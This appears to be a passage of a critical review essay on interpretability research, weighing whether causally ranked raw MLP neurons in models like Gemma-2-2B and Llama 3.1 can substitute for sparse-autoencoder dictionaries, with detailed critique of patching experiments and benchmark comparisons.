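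A closely matched pair therefore gives a short, readable list of neurons, but it can also hide neurons that the behaviour depends on. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that helps to produce the names of capital cities. They tested it on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and on most of them they could make the model name the state instead of the capital by changing only this neuron. They found it with the activation×gradient form of RelP, which needs no contrast prompt. They might well have missed it if they had compared the Dallas question with one about a Californian city, because both questions ask for a capital and the neuron's activation may hardly differ between them.

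## The claim and the Gemma-2-2B experiment behind it

*Do we need sparsity afterall?* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where researchers often post informal work on AI safety. The post appears to be by Giuseppe Birardi, because its author describes the project in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) as his own earlier research. It dates from late November 2025 at the earliest, since it cites a version of Arora and colleagues' work from the 20th of that month. Birardi wrote it as part of an application to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and spent about 20 hours on it over eight days. He calls the title "intentionally provocative" and the results "highly experimental".

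Birardi noticed that Arora and colleagues explained their circuits through a few hand-picked neurons that were easy to interpret. He wondered whether polysemantic neurons could have just as much influence on an output and still be interpretable. He concludes that causal localisation can "partially substitute" for a learned sparse basis in activation-based interpretation. He is reasonably confident that dense models contain small sets of neurons with outsized causal influence, but less confident that people can interpret them or that the findings extend to other tasks and models.

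### Four premises

Like a dictionary, a causal ranking gives the researcher a short list of units to read. It can replace the dictionary only if four things are true:

1. A few neurons carry most of the effect on the chosen output.
2. A person can tell from those neurons' activations what they represent.
3. The interpretation still holds on prompts that played no part in finding the neurons.
4. The neurons lower down the ranking, alone or together, add little of importance.

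Birardi doesn't set the argument out this way, and weaker versions of these premises could be enough for a *partial* substitute. But none of the premises follows from the others. If only the first is true, a researcher can control the output without understanding how the model produces it. If all but the fourth are true, the explanation is correct but incomplete.

### Reading a unit across several prompts

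The idea came from Birardi's work on dictionary features. In the project with Paulo, a language model takes a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and writes four or five "probe prompts" with a similar structure but different content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers record where each feature peaks on each prompt and label the feature based on the whole pattern.

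One feature in layer 20 shows why this helps. On the original prompt it peaks on "is", as if it detected that word. On the probes it also peaks on "as" and "the", and its highest value by far is on a "the" right before "capital". Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature promotes "capital" as the next token, and label it "Say (capital)". But on two of the prompts the peak comes before "Austin", so the feature might instead prepare the model to output something about capitals in general.

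Birardi reasoned that if this method makes polysemantic dictionary features readable, it might do the same for raw neurons, which would make the dictionary unnecessary. He ran Gemma-2-2B on the Dallas prompt and five probes and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron. The results looked discouraging at first because most neurons were active on several tokens in no visible pattern, and many had both positive and negative values on the same prompt. A minority were active on the same word, or the same kind of word, across prompts.

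He then ranked the neurons by activation×gradient for the token "Austin". Judged by eye, the top 50 looked much less random, often peaking on related words. He had planned to build a system to classify and group neurons automatically, as he had done with dictionary features, but ran out of time. Without reliable labels he had nothing to test, so he reversed the order of work: he would first find the neurons that controlled the answer, then try to interpret them.

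### From Austin to Sacramento

The main experiment uses the Dallas prompt and the same sentence with "San Francisco" in place of "Dallas". The output measure is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". This difference starts at −6.15 on the Dallas prompt, where Austin has a probability of 33.5% and Sacramento 0.07%.

Birardi scored the neurons in layer 19 by δ×gradient and kept those with the highest positive scores. At several token positions at once, he then added each neuron's δ to its activation on the Dallas prompt, which set it to its value on the San Francisco prompt. The gap rose by 5.71, to −0.43, and Sacramento's probability rose to 15.4%.

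This was not quite enough to change the answer. A gap of −0.43 leaves Austin about one and a half times as likely as Sacramento, at roughly 24%. The post puts Sacramento at "rank 1" after patching, which makes sense only if the ranks start from zero. The δ×gradient scores had predicted a rise of 7.70, about 35% more than the measured one. A rise that large would have put Sacramento ahead, so the approximation error led to a wrong prediction that the answer would flip.

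Neuron 270 in layer 19 (L19.270) dominated the scores, with both a large δ and a large gradient at the last token, "is". Patching the selected neurons at several positions raised Sacramento's logit by 5.71. The summary at the top of the post attributes this increase to a "single neuron", L19.270, but Birardi gives no measurement for that neuron alone. It accounts for roughly 70–80% of the *predicted* effect, or 5.4 to 6.2 out of 7.70. If its real effect fell short of the prediction by the same proportion as the total did, it would be between 4.0 and 4.6.

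Two other figures are hard to reconcile. Birardi attributes 88% of the effect to the last position, but he also found that patching several positions worked about 5.5 times as well as patching one. If that one position had been the last, adding the others should have multiplied the effect by only about 1.14. The single-position run may have patched a different token, or the 88% may be a share of the predicted effect, and patching the last position alone moved the gap by only about 1.0. The second possibility would weaken the claim about L19.270, whose predicted effect is mostly at the last position.

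The experiment also came after nine failed attempts at steering the model, and Birardi picked layer 19 based on an impression from earlier results. The experiment is good evidence that neurons found by δ×gradient *can* shift a factual answer, but much weaker evidence of how often they would if the layer and the pair of prompts were fixed in advance.

### Twelve runs on one pair of prompts

In a second set of experiments, Birardi patched only the last token but used neurons from several layers. He varied the number of neurons, the range of layers and the strength $\alpha$, which multiplies δ before he adds it. The answer flipped from Austin to Sacramento in 9 of 12 runs. The gap started at −6.125 and appears to have risen by 7.1 to 7.4 in the best runs, which would put Sacramento about 1 ahead.

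When Birardi chose the highest-scoring neurons from layers 18–25, five were enough. Those eight layers contain 73,728 neurons, so this is the best evidence in the post that a few neurons can have a large effect. Results improved as $\alpha$ rose to 1, then levelled off or got slightly worse. The predicted effects were close for small sets but too high for larger ones. When a reader asked how to improve results for larger sets, Birardi suggested patching 10 to 50 neurons, recomputing the scores and repeating. He warned that this could drift towards optimising the logit gap instead of copying what the other prompt had produced.

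All twelve runs used the same two prompts, so the 9 out of 12 shows that the result holds under some changes of setting. It isn't a general success rate, because it doesn't measure how often the result would hold for Denver or for a question unrelated to capitals.

Birardi ran several controls:

- Subtracting δ instead of adding it moved the gap the other way in all twelve runs.
- Patching random neurons, or shuffled values, had almost no effect.
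- Patching at the wrong position worked less well.
- Taking the activations from the wrong source prompt also worked less well, but kept a fair part of the effect.

These controls make it very unlikely that the shift came from a general disturbance to the model, but they are easier to pass than they look. If the output responds roughly linearly to a neuron, reversing the change to that neuron has to reverse the shift in the output. The first control therefore confirms that the gradient was about right, but doesn't show what the neuron represents. Most randomly chosen neurons have a small δ, a small gradient or both, so copying their values across changes the output very little.

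A stricter control would use neurons from the same layers with equally large δs but small gradients. Birardi and Paulo came closer to this with dictionary features, matching their random sets to the chosen ones in size and in the number of features per layer. In three of their four subject areas, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. A fall in the old answer is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right units, since random changes can cause it too. Birardi lists "matched-magnitude ablations" among the next steps for the neuron work.

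The result with the wrong source prompt has two possible explanations. Birardi suggests that some of the neurons encode the relation "capital of the state containing X", which all such prompts share. But the measure is Sacramento's logit minus Austin's, and activations from a prompt about any other state would lack the information about Texas, so they could raise this difference just by lowering Austin's logit. Looking at the two logits separately would distinguish these explanations.

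Birardi also found that layers 0–8 had almost no effect and layers 9–17 only a partial one, and he concludes that the information specific to Dallas or San Francisco sits in late layers. This pattern follows at least partly from copying activations at the last token. Early in the network, information about the city is mostly at the token that names it. The last token has no information about which city it is until attention moves it there, so copying its early activations from one prompt to the other transfers little.

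By the late layers, the model may already have worked out most of the answer at the last position, and neurons there might mainly use it to make one word more likely. Copying five of them could then flip the answer without showing how the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The neurons that matter for understanding those steps could be at other positions, and the experiment didn't rank neurons there.

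### Is a large effect surprising?

A commenter on the post asked what was unexpected about finding a few neurons with large effects. The commenter argued that even if the neurons were random, some small set of them would have a large effect, and sorting by gradient would find it.

Birardi replied that he sorts by δ times the gradient, not by the gradient alone. Many neurons with large gradients hardly change between the two prompts, and many that change a lot have small gradients. Neither kind transfers the answer. He also said that what had surprised him was that the top-ranked neurons were easier to read.

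The first reply explains how the method works but doesn't quite answer the objection, because sorting by a product also guarantees large products at the top. The degree of concentration could still be surprising. As a rough estimate of chance, if δ and the gradient were independent random numbers from a bell curve for each of the 9,216 neurons in a layer, the top neuron would typically supply about an eighth of the combined score of the top ten and less than 0.3% of the sum of all positive scores. L19.270 supplied 70–80% of the predicted effect of the neurons that Birardi patched, far more than we would expect under these assumptions unless he patched only one or two.

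Real activations tend to have more extreme values than a bell curve, so chance alone would produce more concentration than the calculation suggests. A fairer baseline would keep the real δs and gradients but shuffle which neuron gets which gradient, then rank the neurons again. If the top neuron still had most of the total score, L19.270 would not be special. Birardi did run a shuffled control, but he used it to check the effect of an intervention, not to measure how concentrated a new ranking would be.

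The commenter is right that a large effect proves little by itself. A dictionary's main attraction is that people can interpret its features, so the case for replacing it depends heavily on Birardi's second reply.

### Are the top neurons easier to read?

Birardi compared the top-ranked neurons with the rest by measuring how every neuron in the model behaved across his probe prompts. The table gives means and standard deviations.

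| Measure | Top 100 by δ×gradient | All 239,616 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Density: share of tokens with activation above a threshold | 0.121 ± 0.048 | 0.095 ± 0.049 |
| Sparsity ratio: (maximum − mean) / maximum | 0.718 ± 0.059 | 0.672 ± 0.052 |
| Mean height of the peak, as a z-score with the sign ignored | 7.95 ± 11.62 | 4.13 ± 4.29 |

The top neurons were active on more tokens than the average neuron, so they are not sparse in the way that dictionary features are. But their peaks were 93% higher relative to the rest of the prompt. Birardi interprets this to mean that a neuron can be active on many tokens and still be readable, as long as one peak stands out from the background.

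There are two reasons to be careful with the 93%. First, a quantity that can't fall below zero and has a mean of 7.95 and a standard deviation of 11.62 must have a very lopsided distribution. A few neurons with very large peaks could account for much of the difference, while the typical top-100 neuron looks like any other. The medians would settle this, but Birardi gives only means. Second, his summary describes neurons in general as having sparsity ratios of 0.77–0.85, which would mean that the top 100 have *less* pronounced peaks than usual.

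The z-scores are also puzzlingly large. Birardi describes them as peak activations in units of the standard deviation within a prompt. But in a list of $n$ numbers, no number can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. The Dallas prompt has nine tokens, counting the one that marks the start of the text, so its z-scores can't exceed about 2.8. An average of 7.95 would require prompts of at least 65 tokens, but the example probes are single short sentences.

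Birardi may have reused a score from the dictionary project. An earlier forum post on that project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes a score that measures peaks against the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. That score has no upper limit and becomes huge when a neuron's activation barely changes over most of a prompt. If he used it here, some of the high scores could reflect this low variation more than a strong peak.

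The way he chose the neurons also favours high peaks. A neuron can have a large δ only if its activation is far from zero on at least one of the two prompts, which makes a prominent peak more likely. Birardi reports a correlation of 0.39 between peak height and the size of δ. He takes this as a natural result of neurons responding strongly to specific things, which may be true. But δ measures only how much a neuron changes, and causal influence enters the ranking through the gradient. We therefore need to know whether neurons with equally large δs but small gradients have lower peaks. If they don't, the causal half of the score contributes nothing to readability, and Birardi could have found the same peaks by looking for neurons that change a lot between prompts.

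Even a real difference in peak height would be only indirect evidence that the top neurons are easier to interpret, because a polysemantic neuron could peak sharply in every passage, each time for a different reason. To show that the top neurons are easier to interpret, someone has to interpret them and check whether the interpretations are correct.

### Two neurons up close

Birardi's main example of a readable neuron is L20.1330, the third-ranked candidate, which is more active on the Dallas prompt than on the San Francisco one. It peaks on "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin" in prompts with quite different wording. On the Dallas prompt it also peaks on "is", just before the model has to name the capital. He suggests that the neuron has a "Say(Austin)" role, both representing the place and helping to produce its name.

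The pattern is suggestive, and it shows how comparing prompts can help with a neuron that is active almost everywhere. But the probes covered only Dallas, Austin, Texas, capitals and containment, and peaks on three Texan place names fit a neuron for American places as well as they fit one for Texas. The lower activation on the San Francisco prompt counts somewhat against the broader label, but only at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. "Say(Austin)" is also a claim about what the neuron does, and Birardi reports no test in which he changed this neuron alone.

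Someone reading such a pattern also knows what answer to expect. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) points out that people who interpret a unit use much more than the passages that activate it, including the prompt and the surrounding units. Many units would be impossible to label without this context, but it also makes it easy to find Texas in the activations of a neuron chosen for its effect on "Austin". Nobody scored Birardi's interpretations blind, for instance by asking people to label a mix of top-ranked and random neurons without knowing which were which.

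Birardi did test L18.3428 individually. He chose it for its large negative peaks, and it did not rank high for influence on "Austin". Its activation is strongly negative on "is" when the next word will be the answer to a factual question, but nearly neutral on "is" elsewhere. A negative activation can raise the right answer's logit if the neuron's output direction lowers that logit. In a worked example in the post, an activation of −3.25 times a write score of −0.6 gives a push of +1.95 towards "Austin".

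Birardi then changed the neuron at the last token of the Dallas prompt and measured Austin's lead over four other words:

- Against "Dallas", setting the neuron to zero cut Austin's lead by 0.13–0.14.
- Against "Sacramento", setting it to zero *increased* the lead.
- Against "Texas", setting it to zero increased the lead slightly.
- Against "the", adding between 0.25 and 2 to the activation increased the lead by about 0.1–0.15, while large changes in either direction reduced it sharply.

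These effects are much smaller than 1.95, and the last result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If a negative activation promotes "Austin", then making it less negative should weaken "Austin", unless it weakens "the" even more. The post's summary nevertheless calls the neuron "interpretable in isolation" within a narrow range of activations, as a feature that selects meaningful words over generic ones. Later in the post, Birardi more cautiously describes it as "neither noise nor a clean semantic unit". This description fits the results better, because the neuron's apparent role changes with the word that "Austin" competes against.

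L18.3428 is weak evidence about whether *top-ranked* neurons are readable, because it wasn't top-ranked. It shows that an activation pattern can suggest a neat role that an intervention then fails to confirm. L20.1330 might have done better, but the post doesn't apply the same test to it.

### Other prompts and missing neurons

Birardi examined the neurons only on a small family of prompts about cities, states and capitals. For dictionary features, Birardi and Paulo say explicitly that this restriction is part of the method. A feature can be "monosemantic enough, in the context of the prompt family under study" even if it responds to other things in other prompts. They suggest that the same approach could "in principle" work for raw neurons, but their revised paper of June 2026 still presents this as a possibility and gives no results for it.

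A label based on such a family may fail on other text, and some evidence from the dictionary project suggests that this could be a particular problem for the top-ranked neurons. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that when the city or other entity in a prompt changed, about 80–92% of the early-layer features carried over, but only 0–50% of the late-layer ones did. The neurons that flipped Austin to Sacramento came from late layers. Neurons may not follow the same pattern, since each one is active on far more prompts than a dictionary feature, but a neuron that stays active may also serve a different function.

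In a separate test on safety prompts, patching neurons changed the first token of the base model's reply but did not stop the instruction-tuned model from refusing. The summary's claim that top-ranked neurons had 221 times the effect of random ones comes from this test, though it appears beside the peak statistics from the capitals work.

The least tested premise is that the ranking misses little that matters. Copying five neurons from the San Francisco prompt was enough to change the answer, but this doesn't mean the model normally depends on those five. Faithfulness and completeness scores for the five neurons would help show whether it does, but Birardi reports neither.

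The dictionary project gives one reason to doubt that a ranking would be enough. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas prompt. This worked for 40 of the 49 states when they used features that their method had grouped by meaning, but for at most 6 when they used the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of meaning.

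The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the method with labelled groups got up to seven attempts per state, each with a different combination of groups, while the influence ranking got one. Per attempt, the labelled groups succeeded about 30% of the time and the ranking about 12%. The ranking also used no contrast prompt, so it could have favoured features that matter for any question about a capital, and δ×gradient might have done better.

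But some features in the project worked only as a group. The researchers tried to make the model answer questions about other companies' founders with the name of Facebook's founder. Amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never produced that name at any of the four strengths they tried, but amplifying all 67 features in the group did.

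## Benchmark tests of neurons against learned features

Birardi didn't run a dictionary on the Austin and Sacramento prompts, so his experiment doesn't show whether learned features would have worked better than his neurons. Other researchers have compared the two on the same tasks. Dictionaries did much better in the early comparisons, but those results depended on which numbers inside the model were counted as neurons.

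### Why neuron circuits looked too large

Marks and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence.

| Sentence type | Example | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

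"Sparse Feature Circuits" used SAEs to split the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into features. It used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, built a circuit from the features with the largest effects, then repeated the procedure with neurons. In Pythia, 100 feature nodes reproduced more than half of this preference on held-out sentences, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half. The corresponding numbers in Gemma were 500 and 50,000. In the completeness test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the preference, while it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same.

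We would expect this if superposition spreads "plural subject" over many neurons, since one feature can then replace all of them.

But the "neurons" here were coordinates of the same vectors that the SAEs decomposed, and those vectors lack a privileged basis. Each vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so a circuit of 50,000 coordinates is equivalent in size to about 22 complete vectors. Selecting that many hardly narrows down which coordinates matter within each vector.

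The node counts also make feature circuits look smaller than they are, because an SAE's error term counts as one node although it is a vector of 2,304 numbers. A feature circuit with 22 error nodes would contain about as much uninterpreted material as the 50,000-neuron circuit. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also tested feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

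### The same tasks with MLP activations

Arora and colleagues built on this code and ran the same four tasks on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they ranked nodes on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the vectors had coordinates. The researchers tested SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and compared them with neurons in all three places and with MLP activations.

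Using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs cut the size of neuron circuits a hundredfold, which removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Under integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger, but switching to RelP eliminated the remaining difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position. RelP slightly improved the circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs, but not those built from SAEs on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues claim in their ICML 2026 abstract that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs".

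They also ran the ranking without contrast prompts, comparing each activation with zero instead, and kept the evaluation the same. MLP activations gave the smallest circuits of any representation they tried, including the SAEs, whether they replaced the ablated nodes with means or zeros. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This matters for the proposal to skip the dictionary because it means the small circuits don't depend on a carefully matched pair of prompts that cancels out everything except number.

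The connections between neurons are less compact. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have up to 500,000 connections per example, and pruned the weakest connections. RelP, restricted to direct connections, reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 of them, too many to read one by one. (They call this 10% of the candidates, but it would be 20% of 500,000.) They ran this test only on MLP activations, so it doesn't show whether SAE features would have needed fewer.

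Results on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were similar. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, by a factor of about 100 in the 2B model, and SAEs with 65,000 features did about as well as SAEs with 16,000. Arora and colleagues call the neurons "competitive" with SAE features, a slightly weaker claim than they make for Llama. But Marks and colleagues had needed 50,000 neurons for the same tasks in Gemma-2-2B, so that earlier result can't have been a general fact about neurons in the model.

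### How fair was the comparison?

Arora and colleagues gave the SAEs one clear advantage by keeping the rule that includes an error term in the circuit as a single node if its score is high enough. The neuron circuits had no error term but still matched the feature circuits.

Other choices may have favoured the neurons. The best neurons were MLP activations, but the SAEs decomposed only MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. A transcoder is the more natural competitor because its features do the same job as MLP neurons, but Arora and colleagues didn't run one under RelP. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder only with neurons selected by activation. Neither group ranked neurons and transcoder features by the same attribution method.

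The ranking method may also favour neurons in this comparison. RelP includes a rule designed for gated MLPs, and it helped MLP neurons more than it helped SAE features. A method that ranked SAE features better might shrink their circuits too.

A circuit of 200 MLP neurons also isn't a circuit for the entire model. Arora and colleagues tested each kind of node separately, so the attention layers could still carry information from the subject to the verb while all other MLP neurons stayed at their averages. Marks and colleagues combined attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes in the same circuit, and they evaluated only the later two-thirds of it because the early layers deal with specific words. We therefore can't directly compare 200 neurons with 500 features or 50,000 neurons.

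The biggest limitation is the choice of tasks. All four test number agreement, and the underlying variable has only two values, singular and plural. English text requires this distinction constantly, much more often than it requires a fact such as the capital of Texas, so training is likely to dedicate some neurons to it. Even a perfect result on agreement would be weak evidence that 200 neurons are enough for facts, arithmetic or a refusal to answer.

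### Circuits on other tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers more varied tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular concept. The circuit track uses Wang and colleagues' gift-giving task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

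The main score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, over circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. Lower scores are better. On Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report scores of 0.08 for RelP and 0.74 for random circuits.

That is a large difference, but we can learn little about neurons from it, because the nodes in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. It also isn't evidence that RelP is better than simpler rankings, because ordinary attribution patching, applied to the connections between components, averages 0.08 too. RelP did better than attribution patching on the hard science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easy ones (0.15 against 0.11).

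The score also puts very little weight on small circuits, which matter most to someone who hopes to read a short list of units. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 1% of the connections would lose only about 0.01, because those sizes make up only a hundredth of the range.

Exact patching didn't always score best in this track, although it should be the gold standard. In Mueller and colleagues' runs on the gift-giving task, it scored 0.02 (lower is better) on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on a small Qwen model, where a version of integrated gradients scored 0.01. They had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that exact patching measures each connection on its own, while a circuit test ablates many together.

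### Searching for a concept directly

The concept track tests both SAE features and individual coordinates. For each task, Mueller and colleagues propose a simple procedure the model might follow. When adding two numbers, for example, the model might track whether to carry a one. To test this, they run the model on "17+25=" and "30+47=", then copy the units that supposedly represent the carry from the second run into the first. The second sum has no carry, so if they chose the right units, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

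Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds these units by learning a new set of axes. Let $\mathbf{h}_b$ be the model's internal vector on the base prompt and $\mathbf{h}_s$ the vector on the source prompt. DAS rotates both with a matrix $\mathbf{R}$, copies the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{P}_k\mathbf{R}\,(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b),$$

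where $\mathbf{P}_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The model then finishes its computation from $\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{new}}$. At first $\mathbf{R}$ is random and the answers are mostly wrong. Training adjusts $\mathbf{R}$, and leaves the model's own weights alone, until swapping those $k$ directions changes the answer in the way that the hypothesis predicts.

If $\mathbf{R}$ only reorders the coordinates, DAS swaps individual neurons. Swapping neurons is therefore a special case of DAS, and a well-trained rotation should do at least as well as any equally large set of neurons. In the two-neuron example, turning the axes by 30° put the whole effect on one unit. DAS looks for a rotation like that, but fits it to many pairs of prompts at once.

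This makes DAS a third option besides ranking neurons and training a dictionary. It needs no dictionary and doesn't require the concept to correspond to a neuron, but the researcher has to name the concept in advance and supply prompts that isolate it. DAS can therefore only test a concept the researcher already has in mind, while a dictionary or a ranking can reveal unexpected ones.

For coordinates and SAE features, Mueller and colleagues instead learned a mask that selects which units to copy. They trained it on the same predicted answers as DAS, pushing each entry towards 0 or 1. The table gives average scores across layers, with Gemma-2-2B first and Llama 3.1 8B second.

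| Concept | DAS | Individual coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 79 / 78 | 56 / 57 | 48 / 56 | 43 / 49 |
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 95 / 90 | 89 / 85 | 76 / 74 | 62 / 74 |
| Addition: carrying a one | 31 / 52 | 33 / 52 | 32 / 41 | 30 / 35 |
| City: continent | 75 / 69 | 63 / 64 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 52 |
| City: country | 57 / 54 | 50 / 52 | 48 / 51 | 49 / 48 |
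| City: language | 63 / 60 | 53 / 57 | 52 / 48 | 46 / 48 |

DAS did best on almost everything except the carry, which no method found convincingly. The model may not add that way. If we include the easy science questions, there are 16 combinations of model and concept. Averaged across layers, SAE features beat individual coordinates in one combination, tied in one and lost in 14. At the best layer, they won in four and tied in one, so their disadvantage is less consistent than the averages suggest.

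The individual coordinates come from the residual stream, not from MLP neurons, and were selected with a learned mask rather than a causal ranking, so this result isn't a win for neurons. It does count against SAEs as a way of isolating a concept that the researcher already has in mind. It doesn't show that a few neurons are enough, because the score doesn't reward using a small set.

### Countries and continents in GPT-2

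An earlier test shows how large these sets can be. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried to change the country that the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, and to change the continent without changing the country. For example, if we copy the country from Tokyo to Toronto, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They used 40 cities and intervened on the residual stream at the city's name. Their score averages the accuracy on the two facts, so an intervention that does nothing scores at least 50% because it preserves the fact that should stay the same.

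In layers 1 and 5, DAS scored 94–96% and individual coordinates scored 71–73%. Of the four public SAEs, the one from OpenAI scored about the same as the coordinates, at 70–73%, and the other three scored between 39% and 64%. The high DAS score shows that GPT-2 represents the two facts in separable directions, and that neither the coordinates nor the SAE features captured those directions well.

The mask copied about 88–89% of the coordinates from the other city to change the country, and about 12% to change the continent. In both cases the answer about the country was right at least 96% of the time, and the answer about the continent less than half the time. So the mask mostly determined which city supplied the bulk of the vector, and hardly separated the two facts. DAS also used a large share of its directions, 67–76% for the country and 21–31% for the continent.

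Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the original vector with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's knowledge about the cities remained. At layer 1, OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of this knowledge, while another SAE preserved almost none. Yet with the second SAE, the model gave the right country 82–86% of the time in the swapping test, which is hard to explain unless the swaps kept something that the reconstruction lost. Reconstruction errors alone therefore can't account for how the four SAEs ranked.

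### Stories and steering

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare SAE features with MLP neurons on how story-like a text is, a much broader property than grammar. They scored 13,530 short texts on this property, based on characters, sequences of events and the world described. They then selected every neuron or feature whose average activation correlated at 0.5 or higher with the score, and ablated the whole set.

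The feature sets were smaller than the neuron sets in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, there were 1,211 features and 4,157 neurons. On 394 texts that people had rated for how story-like they were, ablating either set worsened the model's predictions more for the more story-like texts. The correlation between the rating and how much the predictions worsened was about the same for both sets in GPT-2 (0.84 for neurons and 0.83 for features), but higher for features in Gemma-2-2B (0.86 against 0.65) and Llama (0.84 against 0.65).

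The difference was larger when the models wrote their own stories. On a scale from 1 to 5, ablating the features lowered the story score by about 1.5 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, while ablating the neurons lowered it by 0.6 and 0.5. After we subtract the effect of ablating random sets of the same size, the features had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of the neurons. Compared with random ablation, ablating the features also reduced accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. Ablating the neurons had little effect on this accuracy.

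This is the best result for dictionaries among the recent comparisons, but it doesn't test causal localisation. Liu and colleagues selected units by what they respond to, and a neuron can be active on stories without doing much to produce them. Ranking the neurons by their effect on the output might have given a smaller and more powerful set. The features also came from the residual stream, which includes the output of attention and all earlier layers, whereas the neurons came only from the MLPs. Liu and colleagues caution that the features' larger effect doesn't prove that residual-stream representations matter more.

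Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, do start from a causal ranking. They looked for small sets of neurons that, when changed, make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. These neurons are coordinates of attention-head outputs at the last token, and such outputs also lack a privileged basis. They ranked the neurons by the average activation difference multiplied by a gradient modified much as in RelP, then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and by how much.

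On six tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt, the three models averaged 1–4% accuracy without intervention. Ranking the neurons once and changing the top 64 by a common factor raised this to 53–72%, and the repeated adjustments raised it to 86–89%. In one translation task, some of the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit lowered the correct answer's logit, and the best strength for one neuron depended on the strength of another.

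Ernst and colleagues didn't compare their neuron sets with SAE features as circuits. Their closest test was a steering test whose target concepts, 500 for each of two Gemma-2 models, were descriptions of SAE features. With enough neurons, their method performed about as well as recent methods that change the whole residual stream. Steering with neurons can therefore produce text about a given concept, but in this test the concepts came from an SAE dictionary.

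The neurons were also far from specific to each concept. In the 9B model, Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they could steer well, each with a set of 256 neurons. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. A neuron that helps steer the model towards over a hundred concepts may be very useful for control, but it is unlikely to have a simple label for any one of them.

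### Small circuits and readable units

Equal circuit size removes one objection to neurons, which is that their circuits are too large to inspect. If a behaviour took 50,000 neurons but only 500 features, nobody could inspect all the neurons, so it wouldn't matter whether they were readable. It does matter for a circuit of about 200 neurons, because a person could inspect them all.

But size measures only the number of units, which may differ in how hard they are to interpret. A standard SAE feature's activation is never negative, but an MLP neuron's can be positive or negative, and Arora and colleagues describe each sign separately. Their 200 neurons could need 400 descriptions, each of which might still cover several unrelated things. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Feature circuits have a similar problem. To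 get circuits small enough to annotate by hand, Marks and colleagues limited them to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and faithfulness was only 0.21 in both.

A small circuit can be uninterpretable. With the right rotation, DAS could put a behaviour on a single direction, which would be the smallest possible circuit. We would know what that direction does on the prompts used to find it, but we might still be unable to explain its activity on other text.

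In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE features in Pythia as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features in the circuits as more interpretable than random features. The researchers also used interpretations of features to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. A person then interpreted the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit, and the researchers ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the subject's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

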